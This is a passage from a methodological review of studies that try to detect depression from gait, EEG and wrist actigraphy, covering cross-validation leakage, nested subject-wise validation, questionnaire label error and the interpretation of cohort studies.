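They then trained a classifier only to recognise the 63 people, without giving it any diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of whichever person it identified separated patients from controls perfectly. A near-perfect score from a record-wise split therefore can't show whether the EEG contains signs of depression. It may still contain them, since 0.939 is high.

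The leaky result also looked more dependable, because its standard deviation across repeated splits was 0.0004, compared with 0.045 for the subject-wise result. A small ± figure therefore doesn't show that a classifier was validated properly.

The leakage test most like a gait test is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals*. They analysed walks of about two minutes by 93 people with Parkinson's disease and 72 healthy people, who wore eight force sensors under each foot. Accuracy was 96.7% when they split individual gait cycles at random, 93.4% when they split whole recordings, and 84.8% when they kept each person's data together. Splitting by recording wasn't strict enough because some people had walked several times, so their recordings could fall in both the training and test data. The best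 classifier for single gait cycles was a nearest-neighbour method, as one would expect if each cycle's closest matches were other cycles from the same walker.

| Data | People | People mixed | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, six activities (Saeb and colleagues) | 30 | 98% accuracy | 93% accuracy |
| Voice, Parkinson's (Datta and Miranda Soberanis) | 32 | AUC 0.892 | AUC 0.693 |
| EEG, major depression (Ugail and colleagues) | 63 | AUC 0.9996 | AUC 0.939 |
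| Insoles, Parkinson's (Li and colleagues) | 165 | 93–97% accuracy | 85% accuracy |

Readers can't use these figures to correct another study's record-wise accuracy, because the inflation depends on the number of people, how distinctive their recordings are and how strong the real signal is. None of the four comparisons uses gait to detect depression. Without leakage, a gait classifier for depression would probably have less real signal to use than one for Parkinson's.

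### Leaks that remain after separating people

Keeping each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set doesn't prevent leakage if the researchers have already used everyone's data to prepare the features. The harm depends mostly on whether that preparation uses the labels.

Scaling usually causes little leakage, because in a study of 100 people, including the test person typically shifts a feature's mean by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Filling in missing values with the overall average has a similarly small effect. Filling them in with the average of the person's own diagnostic group is much worse, because the filled-in values then depend on the diagnosis the classifier is meant to predict.

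Selecting features before cross-validation can greatly inflate the AUC. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity in each. The AUC was 0.998 when they picked the 50 measurements most strongly related to the diagnosis in the whole group before cross-validating, but 0.711 when they picked the 50 again within each training set. Each person had given only one sample, so none of the difference came from repeated recordings.

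They also chose the measurements that varied most, without using the diagnoses, and found no inflation. This is a weak test, because with those measurements the classifier's weights had all shrunk to zero. Its output didn't depend on its input, so a leak couldn't have improved its results.

Gait studies have fewer features, but still enough for this to happen. Suppose there are 42 people in two equal groups and 300 unrelated features that are pure noise. The seven features that happen to separate the groups best will typically each do so by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. A simple classifier that uses those seven will reach about 80% accuracy in cross-validation, by a rough calculation, but 50% on new people.

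The numbers in that example are close to those in *A Non-Invasive 3D Gait Analysis Framework for Quantifying Psychomotor Retardation*, which started with 297 features from 42 inpatients and detected slowing with 83.3% accuracy using seven of those features. The researchers correctly scaled the data inside the cross-validation. To select features, they ran ten folds, kept the features chosen in more than half of them, and then tested classifiers with that fixed set on the same 42 people. Each person's data had therefore helped to choose the features in nine of the ten folds. The researchers openly call this "non-nested selection".

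The noise calculation doesn't show that the result is spurious. Many of the 297 features are correlated, which reduces how much chance could inflate the result, and the paper reports a permutation test with p below 0.001. But it doesn't report whether feature selection was repeated for each shuffle. If it wasn't, only the real result benefited from the selection. A comparison method that didn't use the selected features reached 67%, which was not significant. The 83.3% needs to be confirmed in new patients, with the seven features fixed in advance.

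Augmentation is safe when researchers apply it only to the training data. If they augment before splitting the data, a slightly altered copy of a test recording can end up in the training set. How far Shoryabi and colleagues' accuracy can be trusted therefore depends on whether they made their copies before or after the split. Oversampling should be limited to the training data for the same reason, and because artificial patients in the test set would change the baseline without showing how well the classifier works on real patients.

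Overlapping windows increase the leakage from a record-wise split. With five-second windows that overlap by half, each window shares 2.5 seconds of signal with each neighboring window. If 80% of the windows are randomly assigned to training, about 96% of the test windows share some signal with a training window. A subject-wise split removes this overlap, but splitting one patient's data by time requires a gap between the training and test periods.

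The last kind of leakage is tuning on the test folds, which includes stopping a neural network's training when its test score peaks, as Liu and colleagues appear to have done. In their reply to Little, Saeb's team point out that information also leaks when developers see the test results and adjust their methods, even if the software correctly keeps each person's data out of either the training set or the test set. They recommend setting aside a large test set from the start or repeating the study with a preregistered plan.

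### A nested, grouped procedure

The procedure below keeps each person's data out of either the training set or the test set at both levels, and repeats every preparation step within the training data. A "setting" covers everything the researchers are willing to vary, such as the type of classifier, the number of features and the length of the windows.

```
FIT(people, setting):
    learn from these people only:
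        the values for filling gaps
        the mean and spread of each feature
        which features to keep
    add augmented or oversampled records, if wanted
    train the classifier
    return the classifier with all the stored values

PREDICT(model, person):
    fill gaps, scale and pick features with the stored values
    score every window of every recording
    return the person's average score

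repeat 10 times, with a new random grouping of people:
    divide the people into 5 outer groups,
        each with a similar share of depressed people

    for each outer group TEST:
        TRAIN = the people in the other 4 groups
        divide TRAIN into 4 inner groups of people

        for each setting:
            for each inner group CHECK:
                model = FIT(TRAIN without CHECK, setting)
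                save PREDICT(model, person) for everyone in CHECK
            rate the setting on its saved scores

        best      = the setting with the highest rating
        threshold = chosen from the saved scores of best
        model     = FIT(TRAIN, best)

        for each person in TEST:
            save PREDICT(model, person)
            flag the person if the score is above threshold

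report sensitivity, specificity and AUC, counting people
get intervals by resampling whole people
```

Researchers choose between classifiers in the inner loop, so they report one result at the end instead of the best of a hundred. They also choose the threshold there, before running the classifier on any test person's data.

The ten repeats show how much the result depends on the grouping, but they all use the same 50 people. The training sets overlap heavily, so a standard t-test that treats the folds as independent will exaggerate the certainty of a comparison. Ahmed and colleagues used paired t-tests on 30 such folds and reported that their best classifier was superior, with p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰.

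Researchers disagree about whether to pool predictions from different test groups. Varoquaux advises against it because each group's predictions come from a different model, whose training data included the other groups. Datta and Miranda Soberanis pool them because the AUC is very unstable in a test group with only one or two healthy people. Small depression studies can reasonably report both pooled and per-group results.

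They also found that GroupKFold, a function in the widely used programming library scikit-learn, assigns people to folds by how many recordings they have, so shuffling the rows before each repeat does not change the folds. In their check, GroupKFold produced the same grouping after all ten shuffles, while StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling switched on produced ten different groupings.

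## How accurate the depression labels are

Even when researchers test a classifier on new people, they compare its predictions with labels that may be wrong. If an exhausted new parent scores 11 on the PHQ-9 without being depressed, the researchers label that person as depressed and count a correct prediction of "not depressed" as an error.

### Questionnaires against interviews

The best evidence on the PHQ-9 comes from meta-analyses in which researchers collect every participant's original data instead of averaging published results. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, obtained data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Everyone had completed the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other. At the usual cut-off of 10, the results depended on the interview:

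| Interview | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured, mostly the SCID | 47 | 85% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Fully scripted, mostly the CIDI | 20 | 64% | 88% | 0.84 |
| MINI | 33 | 74% | 89% | 0.88 |

All three rows use the same questionnaire, so the lower sensitivities probably reflect the interviews more than the PHQ-9. Scripted interviews diagnose depression in many people with few symptoms, and the PHQ-9 then appears to miss them. The semi-structured interview comes closest to a clinician's own diagnosis, so 85% is the better estimate of the PHQ-9's sensitivity. A gait study that uses the MINI as its reference standard also has some label errors.

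Accuracy also varies a lot between places. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* reports a sensitivity of 41.6% and a specificity of 96.5% against the SCID among 676 South African patients with chronic illnesses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* reports sensitivities from 27% to 95% in sub-Saharan Africa, at cut-offs from 4 to 15.

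A PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 labels too many people as depressed. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) compared the PHQ-9 with the SCID, a diagnostic interview, in 44 studies. On average, 24.6% of people scored 10 or more, but only 12.1% had major depression at interview. The score doesn't reflect whether the symptoms impair someone's life or whether a medical condition explains them. A cut-off of 14 came closest to the interview prevalence on average, but in any one study it could still be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

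A questionnaire and a diagnostic interview may classify similar numbers of people as depressed but not the same people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* describes a German survey of 4,483 adults in which 2.7% met the questionnaire's stricter symptom rule and 3.9% met the criteria in the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI), but only 1.5% met both.

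### The same patient on another day

Labels from clinical interviews also contain errors. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) measured how well two clinicians agreed when they separately interviewed the same patients on different occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. It reported agreement as kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for major depression was 0.28 in adults, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites, and 0.28 in children and adolescents. For post-traumatic stress disorder in adults, it was 0.67.

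At the four adult sites, an average of about 30% of patients had major depression. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means the second clinician would confirm about half of the first one's depression diagnoses (0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50).

The field trials included patients who had several disorders at once, which probably lowered agreement between clinicians. One clinician might diagnose both PTSD and depression, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, gave another reason in Psychiatric News (2012), describing depression and anxiety as "symptom clusters that can fluctuate during several weeks". Some disagreements may therefore reflect real changes in the patient.

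Structured interviews seem much more reliable. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites a retest kappa of 0.69 for depressive disorders with the SCID, and *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites 0.75 or more for major depression. With a kappa of 0.69, a second interviewer in the same clinic would confirm 78% of the first interviewer's diagnoses.

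Questionnaire scores are fairly stable over short periods. Ajele and Idemudia (2025), in *Charting the course of depression care*, pooled eight studies with 1,208 people and found a retest reliability of 0.82, although results varied widely between studies. Scores can also depend on who asks the questions. In *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, PHQ-9 scores correlated at 0.88 when the same interviewer repeated the questionnaire within 11 days, but the ICC was 0.77 when a different interviewer repeated it after about ten days.

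Even with a reliability of 0.82, a person's score can cross the cut-off from one test to the next. *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version* reported a standard deviation of 6.3 for PHQ-9 scores among pregnant women in Pakistan. Together these figures give a standard error of measurement of 6.3 × √0.18, or 2.7 points. Someone whose usual score is 10 could score 6 one week and 14 another. This variation may explain why three of Renz's participants fell below the cut-off on retest.

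### What a perfect sensor would appear to score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and a sensor detects depression without any mistakes.

| | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, and flagged by the sensor | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not depressed, and not flagged | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

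The questionnaire labels 220 people as depressed, made up of 85% of the 100 who are depressed and 15% of the 900 who aren't. The sensor flags 85 of those 220, so its apparent sensitivity is 85 / 220, or 39%. It also flags 15 of the 780 people labelled healthy, so its apparent specificity is 765 / 780, or 98%. Its apparent accuracy is 85%, compared with 78% for labelling everyone healthy.

The 39% is the PHQ-9's own positive predictive value, which was 35% in the study by Kroenke and colleagues.

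The sensitivity and specificity reported by Negeri and colleagues are consistent with Levis and colleagues' analysis. If 12.1% of people are depressed, as in that analysis, these figures imply that 23.5% will score 10 or more, close to the 24.6% observed. Given the confidence intervals around the two figures, the apparent sensitivity could be roughly 33% to 43%. Negeri and colleagues found a specificity of 89% among people not already diagnosed or in treatment, which would raise the apparent sensitivity to 46%.

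The questionnaire's specificity must be higher than 85% in the general population. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, analysed an American health survey in which 788 of 8,301 adults (9.5%) scored at least 10. If specificity were 85%, about 15% would score that high even if nobody were depressed. The 85% estimate is probably too low for this population because the accuracy studies mostly recruited people at greater risk. If 5% of adults are depressed and specificity is 95%, then 9% will score 10 or more, and a sensor that detects depression perfectly will appear to have a sensitivity of 47% when compared with those scores.

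Many gait studies recruit similar numbers of high and low scorers, but this doesn't correct the labels. If the high scorers come from the population in the table, only 39% of them are depressed. A sensor that detected depression perfectly would match 39% of the high scorers' labels and 98% of the low scorers' labels, for a measured accuracy of 68%. A team that reports 85% accuracy in such a sample has good reason to look for leakage, luck or something other than depression that raises questionnaire scores.

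Label errors also reduce the AUC of an imperfect sensor. If the errors are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with the sensor's output once we know who is depressed, then

apparent AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

where PPV and NPV are the predictive values of the label. Here the last factor is 0.39 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.37. A true AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.61, and a perfect 1.00 becomes 0.68.

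Label errors are not entirely random. About half of the false positives in Kroenke and colleagues' study had a milder depressive disorder. A sensor that responds to mild depression would flag some of these people, and its apparent sensitivity would rise because it had detected real depression.

### Errors linked to how people walk

Some label errors make a classifier look better than it is. Four of the nine PHQ-9 items cover sleep, tiredness, appetite, and slowed or restless movement. Together they are worth up to 12 points, so a physically ill person can reach the cut-off without feeling sad. Pain has no item of its own, but it can raise the score by disturbing sleep and tiring people. Tiredness and pain also slow walking, so the same illness can produce both a wrong label and an unusual gait, and a classifier that links the two is counted as correct.

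An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of the same 1,000 people, 150 have a tiring illness that is equally common among the depressed (15 of 100) and the rest (135 of 900). A sensor flags everyone with the illness and nobody else, so its flags give no information about depression. All 15 ill people who are depressed score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, as do 90 of the 135 ill people who aren't depressed. The PHQ-9's overall sensitivity and specificity are both still 85%.

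The sensor flags 105 of the 220 people labelled depressed and only 45 of the 780 labelled healthy.

| What the sensor detects | True AUC | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, perfectly | 1.00 | 39% | 98% | 0.68 |
| Depression, with 80% sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 | 43% | 79% | 0.61 |
| Only the tiring illness | 0.50 | 48% | 94% | 0.71 |

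The useless sensor has a higher AUC against the questionnaire labels than the perfect one. Testing on people left out of the training data wouldn't reveal this problem, because the illness affects their gait and questionnaire scores too.

It isn't clear how large this bias is in real gait studies. *Diagnostic accuracy of depression questionnaires in adult patients with diabetes* found a specificity of 79.7% for the PHQ-9, and 71.6% for the CES-D at a cut-off of 16. The PHQ-9 figure is lower than Negeri and colleagues' 85%, as expected from shared symptoms, but its interval of 62% to 90% includes 85%. However, specificity was very high in the South African patients with chronic illnesses, and Negeri and colleagues found it slightly higher in people over 60, who tend to have more physical illness.

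The questionnaire's specificity was typically about three percentage points higher in men than in women and about five points higher in older people than in younger ones. This can cause problems because a classifier that detects age or sex from gait can predict some of the questionnaire's mistakes.

Researchers can check for shared-symptom bias if they interview participants. Among participants not diagnosed with depression at interview, they can compare the sensor scores of those with high and low PHQ-9 scores. If those with high PHQ-9 scores have higher sensor scores, the classifier is probably responding to tiredness, pain or mild depressive symptoms. Measuring tiredness and pain separately would help distinguish these causes.

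### Choices that change the task

A classifier learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Boolani and colleagues asked participants about their current mood because they thought a two-week questionnaire could miss the effect of recent events. Their ratings therefore describe mood at the time of the walk, but low mood at one moment isn't enough for a diagnosis of depression, which requires symptoms lasting at least two weeks.

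The choice of PHQ-9 cut-off can change the size of the depressed group several times over. In the American survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 26% of adults scored 5 or more, 9.5% scored 10 or more, and 3.4% scored 15 or more. The scoring rule also matters. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Mental Health Screening Tools After Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* compared two rules in 499 people with mild brain injuries. Both rules required at least five symptoms. Counting only symptoms rated 2 or more gave a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 94%, while counting those rated 1 or more gave a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 64%. Two gait teams that both use the PHQ-9 can therefore train their classifiers to find quite different groups.

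Excluding people with middling scores makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes classification easier. In the Pakistani study, the largest disagreement with the SCID was among women scoring 10 to 14, including 112 who had no depression at interview. Fang and colleagues' study and the best comparison by Boolani and colleagues both excluded people with middling scores.

Leaving out people with intermediate depression scores can make a classifier look more accurate. Suppose a gait measure correlates at 0.3 with a depression score and both follow a bell curve. Comparing the 10% of people with the highest depression scores with everyone else gives an AUC of about 0.66. Comparing them with the lowest-scoring 10% gives 0.78, although the sensor and the strength of the relationship haven't changed. The second comparison also leaves out the people for whom clinicians most need help.

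Healthy staff or students make poor controls because they are less likely than clinic patients to be anxious, bereaved, in pain or short of sleep. A classifier can therefore separate them from depressed patients by detecting general ill health.

If researchers take labels from medical records, people who have recovered still count as depressed, and the sensor may detect the effects of treatment instead of depression. A screening study should leave out people already in treatment, because a clinic wouldn't need to screen them. Existing diagnoses can also be out of date or wrong. At the Houston site of the DSM-5 field trials, 57 patients who entered the depression group because of an earlier diagnosis or matching symptoms were each interviewed by two clinicians. Neither clinician diagnosed major depression in 29 of them.

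Some teams attach one label to many recordings made over several weeks. A PHQ-9 score from early March is weak evidence of whether someone was depressed during a walk recorded in April. A wrong label also applies to every recording from that person, so collecting more of them doesn't average the error out.

### The case for questionnaire labels

Researchers have good reasons to use questionnaires. A semi-structured interview needs a trained clinician, and the 47 studies with such interviews in Negeri and colleagues' analysis had an average of only 239 participants, including an average of 33 with major depression. The PHQ-9 takes a few minutes and has the same questions everywhere, and clinicians already use it to decide whom to assess further. Boolani and colleagues also argue that low mood short of a diagnosis deserves attention because it raises healthcare costs and lowers productivity.

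The PHQ-9 is the right reference standard for a sensor meant to estimate what a patient would have scored on it. Such a sensor might be useful for people who won't fill in the form. It would also reproduce the form's false positives, and clinicians would have to follow up its positive results as they do the form's.

In training, a larger sample can compensate for random labelling errors. In the example, mislabelling shrinks the average gait difference between the two groups to 37% of its true size, so detecting it takes about 1 / 0.37², or roughly seven times as many people as with perfect labels. Having that many people fill in a form may well be cheaper than interviewing the smaller group. In testing, a larger sample only measures the misleading 39% more precisely. A larger sample does not remove errors linked to gait in either training or testing.

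### Better labels

The most useful remedy is a semi-structured interview by someone who doesn't know the sensor result or the questionnaire score. The interviewer can ask whether the symptoms impair the patient's life and whether another illness explains them, which rules out many of the questionnaire's false positives. The blinding is incomplete because the interviewer can see how the patient moves, and slowed movement counts towards the diagnosis. A telephone interview would reduce this influence, but the interviewer might miss real slowing.

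Researchers can do fewer interviews by sampling the low scorers. In the example, they could interview all 220 high scorers and a random fifth of the low scorers, for 376 interviews instead of 1,000, and count each interviewed low scorer five times in the analysis. But only about three of the 15 missed cases would be in the sample, so one more or one fewer would change the estimated number of depressed people by five. Köse and colleagues recommend interviewing a subsample for a related purpose, to measure how accurate the questionnaire is in the population under study.

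Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation. By the formula for averaging several walks, the average of two PHQ-9 scores, each with a reliability of 0.82, has a reliability of 0.90. Ordinary clinical diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.28, would need about ten clinicians per patient to reach 0.80, so a structured interview makes more sense. Averaging doesn't remove the shared-symptom bias, since a person with chronic back pain will probably be tired at every rating. It can also hide a real change in mood if the ratings are weeks apart.

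Predicting the continuous score keeps information that a cut-off discards. A cut-off of 10 puts scores of 9 and 10 in different groups, but scores of 10 and 27 in the same group. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that labels 22% of people as depressed reduces a correlation of 0.30 with gait to 0.21. This makes the relationship about as hard to detect as losing half the participants would. However, a continuous score still includes the tiredness and sleep items, and a clinic still has to choose a threshold for action.

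Noise-aware training uses the labels' expected error rates to fit the classifier. In the example, each person scoring 10 or more would count as 39% depressed and 61% not depressed, and each person scoring below 10 as 2% depressed. If the errors are random and the rates are right, this can keep the classifier from treating every high scorer as definitely depressed and make its scores more accurate as probabilities.

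Sensitivity and specificity are hard to estimate accurately. If both were 85% in the American survey, about −8% of adults would be depressed, which is impossible. Köse and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both rates. With a cut-off of 12 and their most specific assumptions about prevalence, they still estimated that between 1.3% and 8.2% of adults were depressed. Noise-aware training also does not correct the labels in the test set, so researchers still need interviews to measure how well the classifier detects depression.

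## Cohort studies of movement in daily life

A sensor worn for days can record dozens of ordinary walks, and averaging them removes much of the random error found in a single two-minute gait test. It can also record how much people move, when they get up and how restless their nights are. Researchers call these long recordings actigraphy, especially when the sensor is on the wrist.

Daily movement depends on much more than mood. A job, a car, a dog or a bad hip can change a person's step count more than depression does, and researchers can't standardise daily life as they can a walking track.

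### One minute in the laboratory and three days at home

*Associations Between Depression Symptom Severity and Daily-Life Gait Characteristics* offers the most direct comparison of walking in the laboratory and in daily life, because it measured both in the same 71 older adults. Their average age was 78, and none had a gait, balance or cognitive disorder. They walked for one minute in a laboratory with an accelerometer on the lower back, then wore it for three days at home. Eighteen scored 5 or more on the GDS-15 questionnaire, which suggests possible depression.

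The researchers searched the home recordings for minutes that contained more than 50 seconds of walking, and found about 73 per person. For each of these minutes, they calculated the typical time between steps, the main rhythm of the steps and the force. They then summarized each measure over the three days by its 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and standard deviation, which gave 12 daily-life features.

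Age, gender and the three measures from the laboratory walk explained 6% of the variance in depression scores. Adding the 12 daily-life features raised this to 30%.

The 30% model also includes the laboratory walk, and the researchers didn't report a model with daily walking alone, so the result doesn't show that daily walking is five times as informative as a laboratory walk. The strongest single correlation with depression came from the laboratory, where a longer time between steps went with a higher depression score (0.39). The strongest correlation for a daily-life feature was 0.31. A sample of 71 people is too small to distinguish between the two correlations.

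R² also rises when researchers add useless predictors. With n people and p predictors already in the model, adding k columns of random numbers raises it on average by

(1 − R²) × k / (n − p − 1)

which here is 0.94 × 12 / 65, or 0.17. Random numbers would therefore have raised R² from 0.06 to about 0.23, and the real features raised it to 0.30.

The improvement in R² from 0.06 to 0.30 may be more convincing than those values suggest. In 71 people, they would normally give a test statistic of about 21 and a p-value near 0.05, but the paper reports 32.9 and 0.001. The published R² values may already be adjusted for the number of predictors, which could explain the difference. Either way, the researchers fitted and scored both models on the same 71 people, so nobody knows how much of the 30% explained variance would remain in new people.

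### The fastest minutes

In the home recordings, only faster walking was clearly related to depression. The time between steps correlated with depression at 0.31 in a person's quicker minutes, compared with 0.13 in typical minutes and 0.02 in slow ones. The researchers argue that anyone may walk slowly in a crowded shop or when tired, so a person's quicker minutes better reflect what they can do.

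The same paper looks for this pattern in 215 people in London with a history of depression. Their phones recorded acceleration, and they filled in the PHQ-8 every two weeks, completing 659 questionnaires. When the cadence of a person's faster walking was six steps a minute lower, their PHQ-8 score was 0.26 points higher on average on a scale from 0 to 24, a difference far too small to identify anyone as depressed.

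Even this small association is doubtful. The paper gives p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 for the two measures of fast walking and describes them as corrected for testing 12 features. But they match the uncorrected values calculated from the t statistics in the same table. The stated correction would raise them to about 0.11 and 0.16, and neither is significant.

About 71% of the expected acceleration data from the phones was also missing, compared with 3% for the sensor on the lower back, probably because continuous recording drains the battery and uploading uses a lot of data. Force measured by the phones showed no association with depression. The researchers point out that a phone in a handbag registers a step differently from one in a pocket.

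Lee and Ko found a similar pattern in 20 older women with diagnosed depression and 20 without. The women wore a monitor on one ankle for three weekdays. Those with depression took 2,795 strides a day, compared with 4,749 for the others. Both groups had a similar number of minutes with 15 strides or fewer, which are mostly pottering about. But the depressed women had 4 minutes a day with more than 40 strides, while the others had 16. A minute with more than 40 strides is close to a full minute of walking, so the difference could reflect how long the women kept walking as well as how fast.

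The share of strides in the busier minutes separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.95). The cut-off was chosen using the same 40 women and classified 31 of them correctly.

The recruitment makes this result hard to interpret. Lee and Ko recruited 13 of the 20 comparison women, but none of the depressed women, through churches and other community settings. They recruited 11 of the depressed women through senior housing, compared with five of the others. Women who go to church may well be more active than women in senior housing, whether or not they are depressed. The records, from 2014 and 2015, also don't show whether the diagnosed women were in a depressive episode at the time, and their diagnoses were on average almost 15 years old.

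### A week on the wrist

Enkhbayar, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied far more people in *Passive Screening for Depressive Symptoms Using Daily Wrist Actigraphy and Deep Learning*. They used recordings from a study of Hispanic and Latino adults in Miami, San Diego, Chicago and the Bronx, who had worn a monitor on the non-dominant wrist for a week. They labeled the recordings using scores on the CESD-10, a ten-question version of the CES-D. A score below 10 was normal, 10 to 14 meant mild symptoms, and 15 or more meant higher symptoms.

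Of 1,670 eligible people, the team kept 580 with normal scores and 580 with symptoms, matched on age, sex and body mass index. Matching makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising older or heavier people. The team then assigned 812 people to training, 116 to choosing settings and 232 to testing, so each person's data stayed in one group. This avoids the leakage that affected several analyses of the Depresjon dataset.

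The best of the five neural networks they compared was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a recording in order and carries information forward from earlier parts. Its AUC of 0.80 was the average of three AUCs, each for telling one group from the other two. The test-set counts below follow from the errors the paper reports, and the last column gives the highest accuracy possible from giving everyone the same answer.

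| Group | People in test set | AUC (95% interval) | Accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 161 | 0.857 (0.80–0.91) | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Mild symptoms | 39 | 0.640 (0.53–0.74) | 68.2% | 83.2% |
| Higher symptoms | 32 | 0.889 (0.83–0.94) | 85.0% | 86.2% |

The network's AUC of 0.889 is good for a week of passive recording. Its 85% accuracy is slightly lower than the accuracy of assuming that nobody has higher symptoms. The network ranks people well, but its threshold produces many false alarms, which lowers its accuracy. A related network flagged 21 of the 32 people with higher symptoms and 25 of the other 200, so fewer than half of the people it flagged had higher symptoms.

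Mild symptoms were much harder to detect. One of the networks found 16 of the 39 people with mild symptoms and wrongly flagged 61 others. A screening tool has most to add in milder cases, because doctors are more likely to know about the severe ones already.

The 0.889 is also based on only 32 people. Enkhbayar and colleagues argue that more than 17 million training samples reduce the risk of overfitting, but those samples are half-minute segments of recordings from 812 people. Because each label applies to a person, not a segment, the real sample size is closer to 812.

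### What the even split does

A classifier's positive result is much more likely to be correct in a study sample built so that half the people have depression than in a clinic. Lee and Ko's cut-off had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 90%. It flagged 15 women, of whom 13 had depression, a positive predictive value of 87%. In a clinic where 70 of 1,000 patients have depression, the same cut-off would flag about 46 of them and 93 patients without depression, for a positive predictive value of 33%. Lee and Ko warn that fixing the proportion of participants with depression at 50% limits what the predictive values mean.

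In the wrist study, half of the matched cohort had symptoms, but only 71 of the 232 test participants (31%) did. A random fifth of the cohort would have contained about 116 people with symptoms, and it isn't clear why the test set had so few. If 7% of a clinic's patients had higher symptoms, the network that made 25 false alarms would be correct for about 28% of the patients it flagged, compared with 46% in the test set.

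An even split also distorts a classifier's scores. Suppose a simple two-group classifier, trained on equal numbers, gives someone a score of 0.6. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. To adapt them to a clinic where 7% are depressed, we multiply by the odds of depression there:

1.5 × 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.11

which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. A clinician who took the 0.6 at face value would think the patient was probably depressed. Enkhbayar and colleagues also added artificial samples for the two smaller groups and penalised errors on them more heavily. That can help a network learn about rare cases, but it makes the raw scores even less usable as probabilities.

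The AUC changes if the makeup of the non-depressed group changes, but not just because depression becomes rarer. A matched sample can contain unusually many people with mild symptoms, who are the hardest to tell from those with more severe symptoms.

### What the light sensor adds

The networks in the wrist study used six signals from the monitor: movement, whether the person seemed to be awake, and levels of white, red, green and blue light. The AUC of 0.889 is therefore not a result for movement alone, and the method can't be reproduced with a sensor that has no light meter.

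Measuring light is reasonable because depressed people may stay indoors more. In this study, people with higher symptoms averaged 1,125 lux during the day, compared with 1,464 for the normal group. But light exposure also depends on the season, the city and the person's work, and the team didn't match people on any of these. In the higher-symptom group, 69% were unemployed, compared with 45% of the normal group. A network could use light and morning activity to distinguish people who go to work from those who don't, much as a classifier could in the Depresjon data.

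Unemployment and depression are linked, so a classifier that relies on signs of unemployment can produce correct answers. It would also flag unemployed people who aren't depressed and miss depressed people with jobs. Training the same network without light data, and testing it separately in people with and without work, would show how much this matters.

The movement differences were modest. Averaged over the day, the higher-symptom group moved about 8% less than the normal group. The gap was widest in the early morning, at about 0.4 standard deviations. We would expect an AUC of 0.889 from a single measure that differed by about 1.7 standard deviations. The networks could do better than any one average because they had a whole week of detail to combine, but the improvement needed is large.

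In the paper, the midline of each person's daily rhythm, which should be close to average activity, was 48% lower in the higher-symptom group. The hour-by-hour figures in the same table give a difference of only 8%, and researchers would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the midline as a marker.

### Larger and newer networks

Enkhbayar and colleagues list eight earlier studies of wearables and depression. Those that reported an AUC had values from 0.68 to 0.96. The highest came from a study of 47 people. By far the largest study, by Price and colleagues, had 8,378 people from a nationally representative American sample and an AUC of 0.68, with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 82%. Selective publication of small studies would produce roughly this pattern, although a study of 80 people also had an AUC of 0.68, and the depression labels differ between studies.

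Newer designs don't resolve the question. Price and colleagues also used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and reached an AUC of 0.89 in 1,232 people. Lee, Kim and Choi reached 0.94 in 352 people, but their network received sleep stages and survey answers as well as step counts. If people have to fill in a survey anyway, the network should be compared with the survey alone.

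The same movement has many causes, a problem that a better network also can't fix. *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis* describes software that estimates walking speed, rhythm and regularity from a wrist sensor, which is difficult because the arm moves independently of the feet. The software's measurements are associated with depression, but also with cardiovascular disease and frailty.

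### Does movement change when mood does?

The comparisons so far are mainly between different people. A clinician who wants to follow a patient over time needs to know whether that person moves less when depressed than when well.

Refisch, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Daily Step Count With Depressive Symptoms*, used an app called ReMAP to retrieve the step counts already stored on the phones of 181 people who had had major depression at some point and 195 who had never had a mental disorder. Everyone completed the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), a 21-question form scored from 0 to 63, at least three times.

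People with a history of depression took an average of 3,454 steps a day, compared with 4,699 for people without one. If the published standard deviations describe differences between people, this gap corresponds to an effect size of about 0.42 and an AUC of about 0.62, almost the same as for right arm swing in the laboratory.

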